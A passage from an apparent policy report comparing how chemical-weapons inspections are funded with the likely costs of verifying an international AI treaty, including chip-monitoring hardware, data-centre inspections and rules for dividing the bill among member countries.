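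But a possessor may be unable to pay. Syria joined in 2013, during its civil war, and said it could not afford the work, so other governments paid for much of it. They are still paying, and inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of undeclared weapons since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* reports that the UK has committed £2.8 million to a voluntary fund for Syria and promised several million more.

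Charging the possessor could also discourage a country from admitting to a hidden stockpile, since it would then receive a bill. The bill is probably minor compared with the diplomatic consequences, but it is a reason to keep a fund for countries that come forward.

The UK's statement adds that the OPCW has now overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile. Possessors therefore have much less to pay for, and the organisation depends mainly on its common budget. Members have argued over that budget for years. In 2021 they put it to a vote, and it passed by 102 to 12 with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. The director-general at the time said that a decade of frozen budgets had reduced the organisation's purchasing power by more than it could absorb.

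The shortage became acute in November 2026. The OPCW was missing about €20 million, a quarter of its budget for the year, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). According to an outside expert cited in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution by October. The unpaid €13.6 million would explain about two thirds of the gap.

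The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff to pause operational work from 1 December, including deployments to Syria that are partly funded by voluntary contributions. She warned that planned operations would stop from 1 January unless members paid very soon, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported. Even countries that had given extra money for Syria could therefore see that work stop because another member had not paid its regular dues.

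### What AI verification would need

Research on AI treaties describes what verification would require in much more detail than what it would cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares methods mainly by feasibility and development time. The main expense listed for each method in the last column below is this report's inference.

| Method | Readiness | Likely main expense |
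|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Could start immediately | Inspectors and cameras |
| Checking chips' locations remotely | Probably needs better protection for chips' secret keys | New or added hardware, and servers |
| Limiting data links between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Modifying and monitoring each site |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | The chips in that data centre |
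| Whistleblowers and interviews | Strong precedent | Staff and protection for witnesses |

Re-running work could be expensive. Verifiers would need about 10,000 similar chips to repeat 1 per cent of what a million chips do. At $25,000 each, they would cost $250 million, which is more than the IAEA spends on safeguards in a year, although the chips would last several years.

The number of sites also affects the bill. Developers can spread the training of one model over several data centres, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips. Small sites cost more per chip to inspect, as the earlier audit figures showed.

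The paper's summary doesn't specify who would pay, but it includes the assumption that governments would be closely involved in the largest AI projects. If they were, public budgets might cover much of the inspected side's cost, regardless of the treaty's terms for companies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate equipment: taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

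The case for separate equipment is that engineers could fit some versions to existing chips and design them for security from the start. Built-in features would reveal more about what a chip is doing, but a country may not trust a rival's chip supplier, and owners might have to replace chips that are too insecure. Replacing 10,000 chips at $25,000 each would cost $250 million. Separate devices for the same chips, at an assumed $500 per chip, would cost $5 million, though the strongest network taps would also need redesigned hardware around the chips.

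Separate equipment would also make it easier for a treaty body to pay. The body could buy the devices, own them and take them back, whereas the cost of a built-in feature is part of the chip's price. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists or DARPA could fund the research, and that companies could volunteer for pilot programmes. In their summary, they do not say who should pay once a treaty is in operation.

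In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival countries could come to trust a guarantee processor in a sealed case. They propose an international body to approve the design, oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. They list the body's tasks without saying how its budget would be divided. They suggest that governments and philanthropists could easily give more to the open-source projects that might supply parts of the design.

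If two blocs could not settle on one processor, each could supply its own, and the chip would work only when both processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which this duplication raises the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. For a $25,000 chip, the second processor would add $1,250. Across a million chips a year, that is $1.25 billion, several times the IAEA's safeguards budget. A treaty that divided only the cost of inspectors could therefore leave chip makers and their customers to pay most of the total.

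Factory checks would be cheaper. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every 1,000. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If testing destroyed the chips, checking a production run of a million would destroy 1,000 chips worth $25 million, or $25 for each chip made. Raising the chance of detection to 95 per cent would take about three times as many tests.

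### One bill divided three ways

Suppose four countries sign an AI treaty and verification costs $100 million a year. That would cover the $12.5 million landmark network described earlier, 1,000 site visits at $50,000 each, and $37.5 million for analysis and administration. The countries and their shares are invented. Country A is rich and has most of the chips. Country B has a large economy but fewer chips, Country C has a middle-sized economy, and Country D has a small one.

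| Country | Share of income | Share of AI chips | Equal shares | By income | By chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 70% | $25 million | $45 million | $70 million |
| B | 30% | 20% | $25 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| C | 20% | 9% | $25 million | $20 million | $9 million |
| D | 5% | 1% | $25 million | $5 million | $1 million |

Country A would pay least under equal shares, and the other three would pay least if chips determined the bill. B is the only country that would pay more under the income rule than under either of the others, because its share of income is larger than its share of chips and larger than a quarter. C and D would prefer the income rule to equal shares. In a vote, charging by chips would win three to one, but a treaty without A would not cover 70 per cent of the chips.

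A might accept the income rule if its own share were capped. If the treaty limited only A's share to 25 per cent, the IAEA's base rate for the United States, A would pay $25 million. The other three would divide the remaining $75 million by income, so B would pay $40.9 million, C $27.3 million and D $6.8 million. The cap would save A $20 million, and B would pay more than half of that.

The chip rule is closest to the chemical convention's charge on possessors. The countries being inspected pay, but the treaty would have to specify whether a chip counts towards the country where it is located or its owner's country. If the four countries have 10 million chips, the charge is $10 a chip. If the treaty charged by location and A's cloud companies moved 500,000 chips to data centres in D, A would save $5 million and D's bill would rise from $1 million to $6 million. A government could also pass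 the charge on to its cloud companies, for which it would be small, at about 0.05 per cent of the $18,400 in yearly rent assumed for a chip.

The IAEA and the OPCW are short of money even though their dues do not strain any large economy. Dues for the AI inspectors would also be easy for large economies to afford, but a country could still pay late, and the rule for dividing the bill affects how much damage that would do. If the inspectors held a reserve equal to one month's spending, it would cover A's missing payments for four months under equal shares, just over two months under the income rule, and about six weeks if chips determined the bill.
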